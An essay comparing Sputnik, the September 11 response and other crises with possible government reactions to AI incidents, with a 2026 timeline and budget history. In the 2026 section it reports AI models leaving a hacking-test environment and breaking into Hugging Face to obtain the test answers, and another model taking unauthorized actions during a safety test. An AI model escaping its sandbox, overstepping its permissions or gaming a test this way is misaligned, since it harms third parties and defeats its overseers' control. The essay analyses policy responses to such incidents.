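# Crises that accelerated technology: Sputnik, 9/11 and Operation Warp Speed as analogies for AI

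## The AI incidents of 2026 and the rival predictions

Governments have sometimes responded to a shock by building a technology faster. The United States founded NASA and the military research agency ARPA after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957. It expanded surveillance and security technology after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and in 2020 it helped pay for Covid-19 vaccines that were ready in under a year. People who write about AI governance use these cases to predict what would follow a serious AI incident, such as a destructive cyberattack by an AI system. They disagree about whether governments would build protective AI faster, build all AI faster, or slow AI development.

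A crash program is a government effort that spends heavily and accepts waste to get a technology much sooner. Restraint means rules, pauses or bans that limit the development or use of a technology. A warning shot is an event short of catastrophe that makes a larger future danger seem real to the public or to officials. Most of the argument concerns frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Defensive AI is AI that people build or use to protect against attacks, accidents or disease, for example by finding and repairing software flaws. Much of it is dual-use, meaning it can also be used for attack, because a model that can find a flaw for the software's owner can find the same flaw for a thief. One answer is managed access, in which the developer gives a capable model first to selected defenders and withholds it from the general public.

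The political scientist John Kingdon, in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, tried to explain why large policy changes come in bursts. He described three mostly separate streams: problems that officials recognize, proposals that specialists have worked out, and the political mood. When the three meet, a policy window opens, and for a short time changes can pass that had no chance before. A crisis can supply the problem and shift the mood, but someone must have a proposal ready. The policy response to an AI incident may therefore depend a good deal on which proposals already exist.

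### The events of 2026

The table covers the main American steps of the year. Some of them bind nobody.

| Date | Step | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Anthropic withholds Claude Mythos Preview from the public and gives it to selected defenders | Acceleration of defensive AI, restraint on release |
| June 2 | President Trump signs an executive order on AI and cyber defense | Acceleration |
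| June 12 | The Commerce Department restricts Fable 5 and Mythos 5; Anthropic disables both | Restraint, until June 30 |
| July 14 | The White House launches the Gold Eagle clearinghouse | Acceleration of defensive AI |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses that its models broke into Hugging Face | The incident itself |
| July 28 | Employees of AI companies ask for tools to slow AI development | Restraint (a request) |
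| August 3 | A House subcommittee announces that it wants a briefing from OpenAI | Oversight, a possible step to restraint |
| August 3 | Fifteen state attorneys general tell OpenAI to stop certain tests | Restraint (a demand) |
| August to early September | OpenAI, then Anthropic, report pauses in some training | Restraint (voluntary) |
| August 27 | More than 100 organizations call for a "global surge" in cyber defense | Acceleration of defensive AI (a request) |
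| October 15 | News breaks of federal subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic | Oversight, a possible step to restraint |
| November 30 | Anthropic announces a delay in training its next model | Restraint (voluntary) |

The year's first step came from a company, Anthropic, which reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of severe software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the security-focused system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. Anthropic kept the model from general release and gave it to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million in usage credits. By June 2, when Anthropic announced about 150 more members in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the first partners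 had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity.

On the same day, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May. Trump gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse for software flaws, together with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. He told the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including frontier models where appropriate. He also told agencies to design a voluntary scheme under which developers could show the government a powerful model up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

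Under Section 3(c) of the order, nothing in Section 3 authorizes mandatory licensing of new AI models. But this doesn't limit officials' powers under other laws, as Anthropic discovered ten days later.

On June 12 the Commerce Department used export-control law to require Anthropic to get a license before exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic responded by disabling Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer. The government did not publish the directive, as Just Security noted in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), so the public account of its reasons comes from Anthropic. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*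 (2026), the company wrote that officials apparently believed someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It said the demonstration it had seen turned up a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt new releases across the industry. Commerce ended the directive on June 30, as Digital Policy Alert recorded in *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026). The hardest restraint the United States imposed that year lasted 18 days and was a response to a suspected weakness with no known victim.

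The clearinghouse from the June order opened on July 14 under the name Gold Eagle. It takes in reports of software flaws, coordinates the scanning that verifies them, and helps get repairs to the organizations that need them. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth spoke of a "wartime footing", but the White House (2026) described Gold Eagle as a use of the federal government's existing authorities and resources. In the June order, Trump had asked the budget office only to look for existing grant programs with money to redirect. Neither measure involves the heavy spending that is part of a crash program.

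Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, reported a break-in by an AI agent, and on July 21 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agent was its own. During an internal test of hacking skill, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had left their test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems to get the answers to the test. OpenAI wrote that its security team had noticed the activity internally, but the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and the attorneys general of 14 other states wrote that OpenAI identified its models as the source only after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and gone to the FBI.

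The attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records, protect whistleblowers, and stop all such tests until it could show that it ran them in a controlled way. The chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee made a milder request, asking for a briefing (House Homeland Security Committee, *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident*, 2026). In their letter, which Ogles (2026) signed on July 31, they said that safeguards on models can also hinder people defending a network.

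### Sequence and cause

Trump signed the order seven weeks before OpenAI's disclosure, and Gold Eagle opened a week before it, so the table's main federal measures were not consequences of the breach. Both responded to a capability that companies had demonstrated. Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) traces them to the newest models' ability to find and exploit flaws, which set off a rush to repair software before criminals could attack it. In its summary of the order, the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) also cited models' new ability to find unknown flaws and carry out complex operations with little human help.

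The pauses in training have a much clearer link to incidents. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Both companies also added monitoring that can stop a model mid-task. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the pauses but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" across the industry instead of ad hoc decisions.

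The press disagreed about what led to "Pacing the Frontier", the employees' petition of July 28. More than 1,200 people at the leading AI companies signed it, according to Fortune (2026), asking the US government to help build the means to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. Nolan attributes the petition to the wave of incidents. Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), attributes the new mood to a summer of unsettling leaps in capability. Both explanations could be right, since a break-in by a model also shows what the model can do.

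The open letter of August 27 is harder still to place. Its signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, according to *100-plus companies call for 'global surge' in AI-powered cyber defense* (Otto, 2026). They wanted governments to fund cyber defense and widen trusted access to capable models, and did not ask for limits on AI development. *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats* (Crellin, 2026) reported the letter against the background of the summer's breaches, but the text OpenAI published, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, does not mention those breaches. The signatories based their case on attacks they expected in the coming months, and they might well have written the same letter without the Hugging Face incident.

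In October, Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, had demanded documents from AI companies about recent safety incidents. CBS News identified the companies as Anthropic and OpenAI in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The inquiry is about the incidents themselves, so the connection between them is clear enough. However, a subpoena compels a company to hand over information and does not stop it from training models.

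Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied that the company's delay of November 30 was a response to a scare, although it looks like the year's best example of such caution. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that Anthropic had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files that make up the model. He wrote that the delay was "not due to any safety or security incidents". A scare could still have influenced the decision indirectly, since Amodei had signed the July petition and published an essay in September calling for a slowdown. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the November essay as a sequel to the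 September one.

The breach did lead to restraint, but only in the weak form of demands, inquiries and short, voluntary pauses by companies. None of the steps in the table is a statute. Government action took a frontier model off the market only once, and that was before the breach.

### Would anger turn against AI or into defense?

Some advocates of an immediate halt to frontier AI development doubt that a warning shot would bring one about. They have drawn up eight conditions that an event would have to meet in order to lead to effective restraint:

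- Likelihood: the event could plausibly happen.
- Timeliness: it comes while prevention is still possible.
- Viscerality: it makes a strong impression on people.
- Suddenness: it happens quickly enough that society does not get used to it by degrees.
- Surprise: it falls well outside what its audience thought plausible.
- Attribution: people believe that AI caused it, whether or not they are right.
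- Backlash: it turns people against further AI development instead of making them want more.
- An available response: a worked-out, legitimate policy has well-placed advocates.

The final condition is again Kingdon's stream of proposals. These writers expect most candidate incidents not to cause a backlash. A cyberattack on critical infrastructure, for example, could certainly be visceral. The 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline caused fuel shortages and panic buying in the southeastern United States without physically damaging anything. People would probably attribute the next such attack to AI, since attackers now use AI routinely. But the same abilities help defenders, as Anthropic itself argued after a hacking campaign misused Claude in 2025. The writers therefore expect anger at the attack to build support for AI defense, unless the disruption lasts so long that the public stops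 believing that defense works.

A pandemic that began with AI assistance would be harder to attribute, given that scientists still dispute the origin of Covid-19. It would also give governments a reason to want more medical AI. On this view, there may never be a warning shot that works, and nobody should wait for one.

The Hugging Face breach partly tests this prediction. Attribution was as clear as it could be because OpenAI confessed, but the breach was not very visceral, since no hospital closed and no one lost power. The attorneys general and the petitioners wanted limits, while Hugging Face, the victim, wanted more AI. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, called in OpenAI's announcement for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere", and OpenAI admitted the company to its program for trusted users. By July 21 the supporters of defensive AI had an executive order, a working clearinghouse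 and several months' experience of managed access, while the supporters of a slowdown were asking the government to help them design one. On Kingdon's account, that difference in preparation alone could explain much of what followed, and it makes the breach a poor guide to what would happen if a plan for restraint were equally far along.

### The nuclear precedents

Others think a disaster would bring heavy restraint. *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, by the pseudonymous writer lc (2022), argues that the public treats man-made disasters differently from natural ones. A virus leaves nobody obvious to punish, whereas a disaster at a large technology company would have culprits whom politicians and journalists already dislike. This was a reply to the common argument that an AI disaster would change little, because governments did little to prevent the next pandemic even after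 Covid-19 killed millions.

The precedent lc offers is Three Mile Island, a Pennsylvania nuclear plant where a reactor partly melted down in March 1979. No death has been conclusively linked to the accident. Regulators halted new licenses for a time, imposed expensive requirements, and approved no new reactor for construction until 2012. But the accident was only one cause of the slowdown, because utilities had been canceling reactors since the mid-1970s as costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly. Dozens of reactors already under construction still went into service.

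Chernobyl, where a reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded in April 1986, was far deadlier, and the response varied by country. Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, and Italy had shut its last reactors by 1990, while France kept building reactors. The Soviet Union modified its other reactors of the same type and kept running them. The last one at Chernobyl operated until 2000.

Readers of lc's post raised objections that hold up well. A country can remove most of its own meltdown risk by banning reactors, but banning AI research would leave it exposed to other countries' AI. Organized opposition to nuclear power also existed before the accident. One commenter pointed out that the restrictions fell on civilian power and largely spared military programs. Another argued that AI would be harder to regulate, because chips and code are everywhere, and that governments may see it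 as the next superweapon. Rob Bensinger commented that the title was too confident, because a warning shot might either delay advanced AI or bring it forward. lc expected the long-term reaction to resemble the one to September 11, with larger budgets for the intelligence agencies. That is hard to reconcile with curtailment, since agencies with larger budgets tend to buy more technology.

Another view is that all these comparisons use the wrong class of events. Politicians could wait for a reactor accident or a terrorist attack before acting, because their own lives were rarely at stake. If a single AI incident could kill everyone, leaders who understand this have a personal reason to act early, as they would if a rival power were preparing for war. On this view, attention to the danger would be enough to prompt action without a catastrophe, and lesser events such as the Hugging Face breach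 or the July petition can attract it. Skeptics reply that most people change their minds about danger when something frightens them, and seldom because of an abstract forecast.

Those who hold this view often cite nuclear weapons, whose power governments understood before anyone had detonated one. The example is awkward for anyone hoping for restraint, because the American government responded to that early understanding by starting a crash program, the Manhattan Project, out of fear that Germany would get the bomb first.

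## Sputnik, 1957: a rival's success and the American response

Fear of a rival's weapons also drove the American response to Sputnik, although this time the rival had already succeeded. On October 4, 1957, the Soviet Union put the first artificial satellite into orbit, a 184-pound metal sphere with a radio transmitter and no scientific instruments. Both countries had promised in 1955 to launch satellites during the International Geophysical Year, a joint scientific program that began in July 1957. According to NASA's *65 Years Ago*, the chief Soviet designer, Sergei Korolev, had planned a large scientific satellite, but when it fell behind schedule, his government told him to launch something much simpler to beat the Americans. Sputnik itself was harmless, but officials in Washington worried that the rocket that launched it might also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States.

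### The first year

Sputnik 2, which weighed 1,120 pounds and carried a dog, Laika, followed on November 3. Four days later President Eisenhower went on television to reassure the country and to name James Killian, the president of MIT, as his science adviser. On December 6, in front of the world's press, the American satellite rocket Vanguard rose about four feet, fell back and exploded. The United States reached orbit on January 31, 1958, with Explorer 1. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory and an Army team under the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun had prepared it in 84 days.

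The Defense Department created ARPA, the Advanced Research Projects Agency, on February 7, 1958. DARPA's *The Sputnik surprise* lists its first areas of work as space technology, ballistic missile defense and solid rocket fuels. Neil McElroy, who became defense secretary five days after Sputnik's launch, wanted an office of his own that could stop the Army, Navy and Air Force from competing over space and missile defense. The services fought the idea, and in the resulting compromise ARPA agreed to stay small, run no laboratories and place its contracts through them. For a time it held nearly all American space projects, but by 1960 it had lost most of them to NASA and the armed services.

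Eisenhower asked Congress for a civilian space agency on April 2, 1958, and signed the National Aeronautics and Space Act, which created NASA, on July 29. NASA opened on October 1 with 8,240 employees. By its count, 8,000 of them came from the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, a government body that had studied flight since 1915.

The National Defense Education Act, which Eisenhower signed on September 2, 1958, was meant to increase the supply of scientists. It set up low-interest loans for college students, paid for graduate fellowships, and gave states matching grants for teaching science and mathematics. It also supported the study of foreign languages.

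### The budgets, and the later jump for Apollo

The federal fiscal year then began in July, so fiscal 1958 began three months before Sputnik's launch, and fiscal 1959 was the first full budget after it. The table combines the National Science Foundation's budget history (the NSF pays for much of American university research), NASA's totals from the *Aeronautics and Space Report of the President*, and ARPA's appropriations. The 1958 ARPA figure is mostly Pentagon emergency money. All amounts are in millions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation.

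| Fiscal year | NSF | ARPA | NASA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 16 | – | – |
| 1957 | 39 | – | – |
| 1958 | 50 | 32 | – |
| 1959 | 133 | 520 | 331 |
| 1960 | 159 | 455 | 524 |
| 1961 | 175 | 215 | 964 |
| 1962 | 261 | 186 | 1,825 |
| 1963 | 321 | 250 | 3,673 |
| 1964 | 355 | 275 | 5,100 |
| 1965 | 416 | 278 | 5,250 |

The NSF's budget grew by a factor of 2.7 in fiscal 1959, and its money for education grew fastest, from $19 million to $61 million. But the total budget had already grown by a factor of 2.4 in fiscal 1957, which ended three months before Sputnik's launch. Part of ARPA's $520 million paid for projects that the armed services had already been funding, so it was less of a crash program than it looks. The agency did not get as much again in any of the next 16 years.

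NASA's budget nearly tripled between 1959 and 1961, which is about as much growth as can fairly be credited to Sputnik. The far larger rise came after May 1961, when President Kennedy asked Congress to commit to a moon landing, six weeks after the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space. Apollo Explorer's *Appendix 5* lists NASA's original request for fiscal 1962 as $1.11 billion, including $29.5 million for Apollo, the lunar program, and the final appropriation as $1.67 billion, including $160 million for Apollo. A year later Apollo received $617 million, according to American Spacecraft's *Appendix H*. By 1965 NASA's whole budget was more than five times that of 1961.

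Sputnik helped make Apollo possible. It led to NASA, and ARPA paid for early work on the von Braun booster that led to the Saturn V moon rocket. But Eisenhower told Republican leaders in February 1958 that he would rather have a good Redstone, an Army missile, than hit the moon, because "we didn't have any enemies on the moon". The decision to go to the moon required a second Soviet success and a different president.

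### Who was alarmed?

The polling doesn't fit very well with the usual story that a frightened public forced the government to act. *Eisenhower for Our Time* (2024), a history of Eisenhower's presidency, describes a survey by Claude Robinson in which 95 percent of Americans knew about Sputnik but 40 percent had dismissed it without serious thought. Eighty percent believed the United States was at least even with the Soviet Union or would soon catch up. Robinson gathered some of the data after Explorer 1 reached orbit, which may have made respondents calmer.

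The historian Yanek Mieczkowski concludes that politicians and journalists created the crisis, with help from defense companies and scientists who saw a chance to get more research money. But Herbert York, ARPA's first chief scientist, remembered Sputnik as a shock to every level of society and government. York worked among weapons scientists and officials, so both accounts may be right about the people they describe.

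Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic leader in the Senate and a likely candidate for president in 1960, did much to keep the alarm going. On November 25 he opened hearings on the satellite and missile programs, and over six weeks 73 witnesses gave more than 1,300 pages of testimony. In January he told Senate Democrats that the winners of the race for space would have "total control over the earth".

Eisenhower thought the reaction was close to hysteria and spent the winter cutting proposals down. An advisory panel wanted an extra $3 billion to $5 billion a year for defense, and he accepted about $2 billion. His own education bill offered 10,000 scholarships a year, partly to head off more radical plans, and he was not sorry when Congress turned them into loans. He was inclined to leave space to the Defense Department until Killian and the other science advisers persuaded him otherwise. He also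 wanted to drop the weaker missile projects, but the government accepted the waste typical of a crash program and put two competing medium-range missiles, Thor and Jupiter, into production.

Much of the work was also under way before Sputnik. The United States spent $3 million on missiles in 1953 and $1.4 billion in 1957. In September 1956, von Braun's team launched a rocket that climbed 682 miles, high enough to release a satellite, but his superiors had warned him not to put one in the nose. Explorer 1 took only 84 days because that rocket already existed.

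The new institutions also drew on earlier plans. A House subcommittee had recommended in 1954 that the defense secretary's office run its own program of basic research, which is roughly what part of ARPA became. Eisenhower's welfare secretary, Marion Folsom, recalled that the administration had turned its education bill toward science before Sputnik, because the fight over desegregation had made it impossible to pass funding for school buildings. Sputnik opened a policy window for plans like these and made them larger and more urgent, but they had first been proposed for other reasons.

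### The missile gap

The alarm also led Americans to seriously overestimate Soviet missile strength. In April 1957 Eisenhower had asked the Gaither Committee to assess a $40 billion plan for bomb shelters. Its report, which the National Security Council discussed on November 7, went well beyond shelters. It assumed that the Soviet Union had already passed the United States in intercontinental missiles, and warned that by 1959 a Soviet attack might find the American bomber force almost defenseless. It recommended an initial force of 600 intercontinental missiles instead of the planned 80. Someone leaked the report, and the *Washington Post* published a summary in December. Democrats accused Eisenhower of allowing a "missile gap", and Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960.

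There was no missile gap. American U-2 spy planes had photographed the Soviet Union since 1956, and *Eisenhower for Our Time* reports that Eisenhower knew from the pictures that Soviet intercontinental missiles were still in early testing. The Soviets were at most a few months ahead in development and had made no preparations to deploy them. Eisenhower could have answered his critics by revealing the flights, but he would not put them at risk.

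The size of the Soviet rocket also misled observers, who took it as evidence of a general Soviet lead in missiles. Soviet engineers needed so much power partly because they could not yet make light instruments or small warheads, and their guidance systems were worse than the American ones.

The race also produced Corona, a spy satellite funded by ARPA and the CIA that first returned film in August 1960. By late 1961, its photographs had helped American intelligence conclude that the Soviets had very few intercontinental missiles. The United States had by then spent four years arming against a larger force than the Soviets had.

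### Two "Sputnik moments" in AI

Some people who want more caution in AI cite Sputnik as proof that a warning shot can spur a complacent government to act. They concede that Sputnik led to faster development rather than restraint, and that a similar shock today could strengthen those who want to beat China to more powerful AI. They also doubt that one event could unite people as Sputnik did, because fears about AI range from lost jobs to human extinction. Robinson's survey suggests that Americans were less united in 1957 than this comparison assumes.

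In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an AI model that matched OpenAI's o1, and commentators soon called it a Sputnik moment. The economist Alex Tabarrok disputed the comparison in Marginal Revolution's *The Sputnik vs. DeepSeek Moment*. After 1957, he wrote, the United States expanded research and education, welcomed foreign talent and lowered tariffs. After R1, President Trump proposed cutting the National Institutes of Health, which fund medical research, by nearly 40 percent and the National Science Foundation (NSF) by 56 percent, while tariffs rose and foreign scientists stayed away. Tabarrok somewhat overstates the growth in funding after Sputnik. He says NSF funding rose more than tenfold by the end of the decade, but the agency's budget did not reach ten times its 1958 level until fiscal 1968.

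Congress did not make the deep cuts the president had proposed for fiscal 2026. It gave the NSF $8.75 billion, down 3.4 percent (Zhang, *Multiple science agencies escape Trump's proposed cuts*, 2026). The NIH received $47.2 billion, up 0.9 percent, and NASA's science programs lost 1 percent instead of the 47 percent the president had requested (Agarwal, *Congress Wraps Up FY26 Science and Education Funding Bills, Avoiding Deep Cuts*, 2026). Still, Congress did not repeat the large increase it gave the NSF in 1959. Zhang noted that the NSF's education programs, the part of its budget that grew fastest after Sputnik, ended up 20 percent below their 2024 level.

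The fiscal 2027 budget is unsettled. A stopgap law funds the government until December 11, and Senate appropriators, unlike the House, have proposed modest increases for the NSF and NASA science (McKenzie, 2026, *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*). Competition with China is among the reasons for the Senate bill, but the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* describes the contest as a race to the Moon in its summary of NASA funding.

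Public science budgets are an imperfect measure of how the country reacted to R1. A space program in 1957 depended on public money, but American AI companies were already competing with each other when R1 appeared, so R1 could hardly have prompted them to start. Tabarrok himself pointed out that the big technology companies spend more than $200 billion a year on research and development, more than the entire federal government. Unlike Sputnik, R1 also gave officials no reason to fear a new weapon aimed at American cities.

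The second candidate was the hacking campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, in which a Chinese state group used Claude to automate 80 to 90 percent of the work. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026) calls it a missed "AI Sputnik Moment". The news made front pages, but Washington's main response was a congressional hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing. A larger attack got even less attention. Between December 2025 and February 2026, someone used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records.

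The essay argues that incidents get attention when someone with authority insists that they matter, as OpenAI and Anthropic did after their own models' break-ins in 2026. Johnson's hearings fit this explanation well. But Anthropic had also publicized the November campaign, with a dedicated report, so authority can't be the whole explanation. It probably mattered that the Chinese hackers were using an American model. Their success did not show that China had better AI, and Americans had no lost lead to recover.

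### A rival's success and an accident at home

American restraint could not have protected the country from the threat Sputnik revealed, because no American law could stop Soviet engineers from building missiles and a pause would only have left them further ahead. Those who had held back looked guilty. Senator Stuart Symington blamed the Soviet lead on Eisenhower's thrift, and Johnson complained that the administration made space decisions within the limits of the annual budget. A race also gives politicians a simple goal, because anyone can see whether their country has caught up.

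When an accident happens at a country's own laboratory, people blame those who hurried. The laboratory is also subject to the country's laws, so officials can remove at least that source of danger by forcing it to stop. After the Hugging Face breach, the state attorneys general could demand that OpenAI preserve its records of the incident, but American officials had no such power over Korolev's work in the Soviet Union.

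But an accident in the middle of a race can have the opposite effect. The Vanguard explosion was an entirely American failure, yet it strengthened the case for a bigger space effort because the country already believed it was behind. The comparison with AI is imperfect, since Vanguard failed to work, while OpenAI's models worked too well and attacked somebody else. Even so, officials who thought China was about to overtake American AI might respond to an accident at an American company by demanding safer models sooner, without asking anyone to slow down.

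## September 11, 2001: surveillance, airport screening and biodefense

On September 11, 2001, nineteen al-Qaeda hijackers armed with knives took over four airliners and killed nearly 3,000 people. The government responded by collecting phone records in bulk and installing bomb scanners at airports, even though no rival had pulled ahead in a technology, as the Soviet Union had in 1957, and no American laboratory had lost control of one. After someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and senators that autumn, the government also paid for many more laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

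### Phone records and Total Information Awareness

President Bush signed the Patriot Act on October 26, 2001. Its Section 215 let the FBI ask a secret court for business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. From late 2001, the National Security Agency (NSA) collected phone records on the president's authority alone, which Bush renewed every 30 to 45 days. In May 2006 the court accepted Section 215 as the legal basis for the collection, and its judges then renewed their order about every 90 days. This account of the NSA program comes from *Statement of David Medine* (Medine, 2014), which Medine gave to Congress as chairman of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency.

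Under the order, certain phone companies handed over the date, length and phone numbers of nearly every call, but not what people said. An analyst began with a number that one of 22 designated officials reasonably suspected was linked to terrorism. The analyst could then look up every number it had been in contact with, those numbers' contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. If each number had 100 contacts, a single search could reach a million numbers.

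The public learned of the program in June 2013 from Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. After an investigation that included classified briefings, the board reported in January 2014 that the program had shown "only minimal value". It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years, the records had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway. The board also concluded that the program was illegal, because Section 215 allowed only the FBI to obtain records and a whole nation's calls could not all be relevant to an investigation. Two of the five members opposed the recommendation to end the program.

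A year later, the digital rights group EFF noted that the board still listed that recommendation as "not implemented". In June 2015, Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, which ended the bulk collection of phone records under Section 215 that November. The phone companies kept the records, and the NSA needed a court's approval to get those within two steps of a particular suspect's number. The agency gave up this smaller program in 2019, and Section 215 expired in March 2020.

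An emergency measure that Bush had to renew every few weeks therefore lasted 14 years. Congress twice postponed the expiration of Section 215 while the program was running, but most of the public and many legislators did not know what the section was being used for. Medine argued that the government should have publicly disclosed this use in 2006. The commission that investigated the September 11 attacks had proposed a stricter test, under which the executive branch would have to prove that a power "actually materially enhances security" to keep it.

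Total Information Awareness was much shorter-lived. With it, DARPA, founded in 1958 as ARPA, wanted to find terrorists by searching credit card, medical, travel and police records, according to IEEE Spectrum's *TIA Is Dead--Long Live TIA*. John Poindexter, a retired admiral who had been President Reagan's national security adviser, ran the office in charge. The Congressional Research Service's *Total Information Awareness Programs* put the budget for the component projects at $137.5 million in fiscal 2003 and $317 million for fiscal 2001 through 2003. Fiscal 2001 ended 19 days after the attacks, so some of the research had probably started before them.

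In May 2003 DARPA renamed Total Information Awareness "Terrorism Information Awareness". That September, Congress removed all the program's funding and ordered that Poindexter's office be "terminated immediately", according to Secrecy News' *TIA Terminated, but NIMD Lives On* (2003). This was the clearest case after September 11 of Congress stopping a technology project outright. However, the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003) made an exception for classified tools to analyze foreign intelligence on terrorism. Comparable research continued elsewhere, and by February 2004 the Associated Press was reporting that the government had quietly resumed work on very similar systems, according to Democracy Now!'s *Total Information Awareness Continues, Under Different Name* (2004).

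### Airport screening

Airport security had been poor for years. Airlines hired the screeners, and turnover exceeded 100 percent a year at most large airports, according to *Aviation Security* (Dillingham, 2003), testimony from the GAO, Congress's audit office. On November 19, 2001, Congress created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) and gave it a year to put federal screeners in 429 airports, and until December 31, 2002, to screen every checked bag for explosives.

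By the summer of 2002, the TSA seemed unlikely to meet its deadlines. GAO (2002) found that it had hired 2,475 of the 33,000 passenger screeners it needed, and that about 200 of a planned 1,100 large bag scanners were in use. But the agency grew from 13 employees in January 2002 to about 65,000 a year later. It met the deadline for passenger screeners and nearly met the one for baggage. At the end of 2002, machines were checking about 90 percent of bags, while dogs, hand searches and other methods covered the rest. Congress gave airports that were behind up to another year. Meanwhile, very little of the 12.5 million tons of cargo that aircraft carried each year was being checked.

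Airport screening expanded quickly but performed poorly in tests. In 2015 auditors with no special training tried to get forbidden items through checkpoints at eight airports, and John Roth, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, called the results "disappointing and troubling". In *Statement of John Roth* (2015), he blamed the technology, the procedures and human error. He also told Congress that checked-baggage screening had not improved between 2009 and 2014, despite another $550 million in government spending. The exact failure rates are secret, but Washington Free Beacon's *Problems Persist in TSA Efforts to Protect Air Passengers* put the checkpoint rate at more than 95 percent. These tests don't prove that screening was useless, because they measure detection and not how many attackers stayed away because they expected a search.

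In *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, the political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart (2011) examined whether the wider spending was worthwhile. They estimated the extra cost of domestic security over the decade at more than $1 trillion, including indirect costs such as time lost in airport lines. They criticized the Department of Homeland Security for rating targets by adding points for likelihood to points for damage instead of multiplying them. Under the department's method, a target that nobody would ever attack could still get 80 points out of 100.

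Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, then calculated how many attacks the new measures would have to stop each year to pay for themselves. They assumed that the measures cost $75 billion a year, that older precautions and a more watchful public had already removed 45 percent of the risk, and that the new spending removed another 50 percent. The break-even number is the yearly cost divided by the product of the loss from one attack and the share of risk the new spending removed. For an attack like the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013, that is $75 billion ÷ ($0.5 billion × 0.5), or 300 attacks a year.

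| Type of attack | Loss per attack | Attacks there would have to be with no security at all | Attacks the new spending would have to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Marathon, 2013 | $500 million | 300 a year | 150 a year |
| London transit, 2005 | $5 billion | 30 a year | 15 a year |
| September 11 | $200 billion | 3 every 4 years | 1 about every 3 years |
| Nuclear bomb at a port | $1 trillion | 1 about every 7 years | 1 about every 13 years |
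| Nuclear bomb in central New York | $5 trillion | 1 about every 33 years | 1 about every 67 years |

In the 12 years after September 11, they counted 54 cases of Islamist terrorists planning or committing violence in the United States, with 19 deaths. Some plots surely failed because of the new spending, but it's hard to believe that without any security there would have been an attack the size of the Boston Marathon bombing nearly every day. They concluded that the increase in spending was too large, though they thought some measures, such as reinforced cockpit doors, were worth the money.

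The result depends heavily on the worst case. Stopping one nuclear attack on New York every 67 years would justify the whole budget, and Mueller and Stewart dismiss that scenario only because they think such an attack is very unlikely. The case for spending on defensive AI would also depend heavily on the worst case. Two people could use the same formula and reach opposite conclusions if one expects AI attacks to resemble the Colonial Pipeline shutdown and the other expects an attack to cost trillions of dollars.

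### The anthrax letters and the new laboratories

The anthrax letters infected 22 people in October and November 2001 and killed five of them. In 2004 Congress created Project BioShield, which set aside $5.6 billion over ten years to buy drugs and vaccines against biological and other unconventional weapons. There is almost no ordinary market for such products, so the government promised to buy them. The first large contract, $877.5 million for a new anthrax vaccine, went to VaxGen, a small company. The government canceled it in 2006 before receiving any doses.

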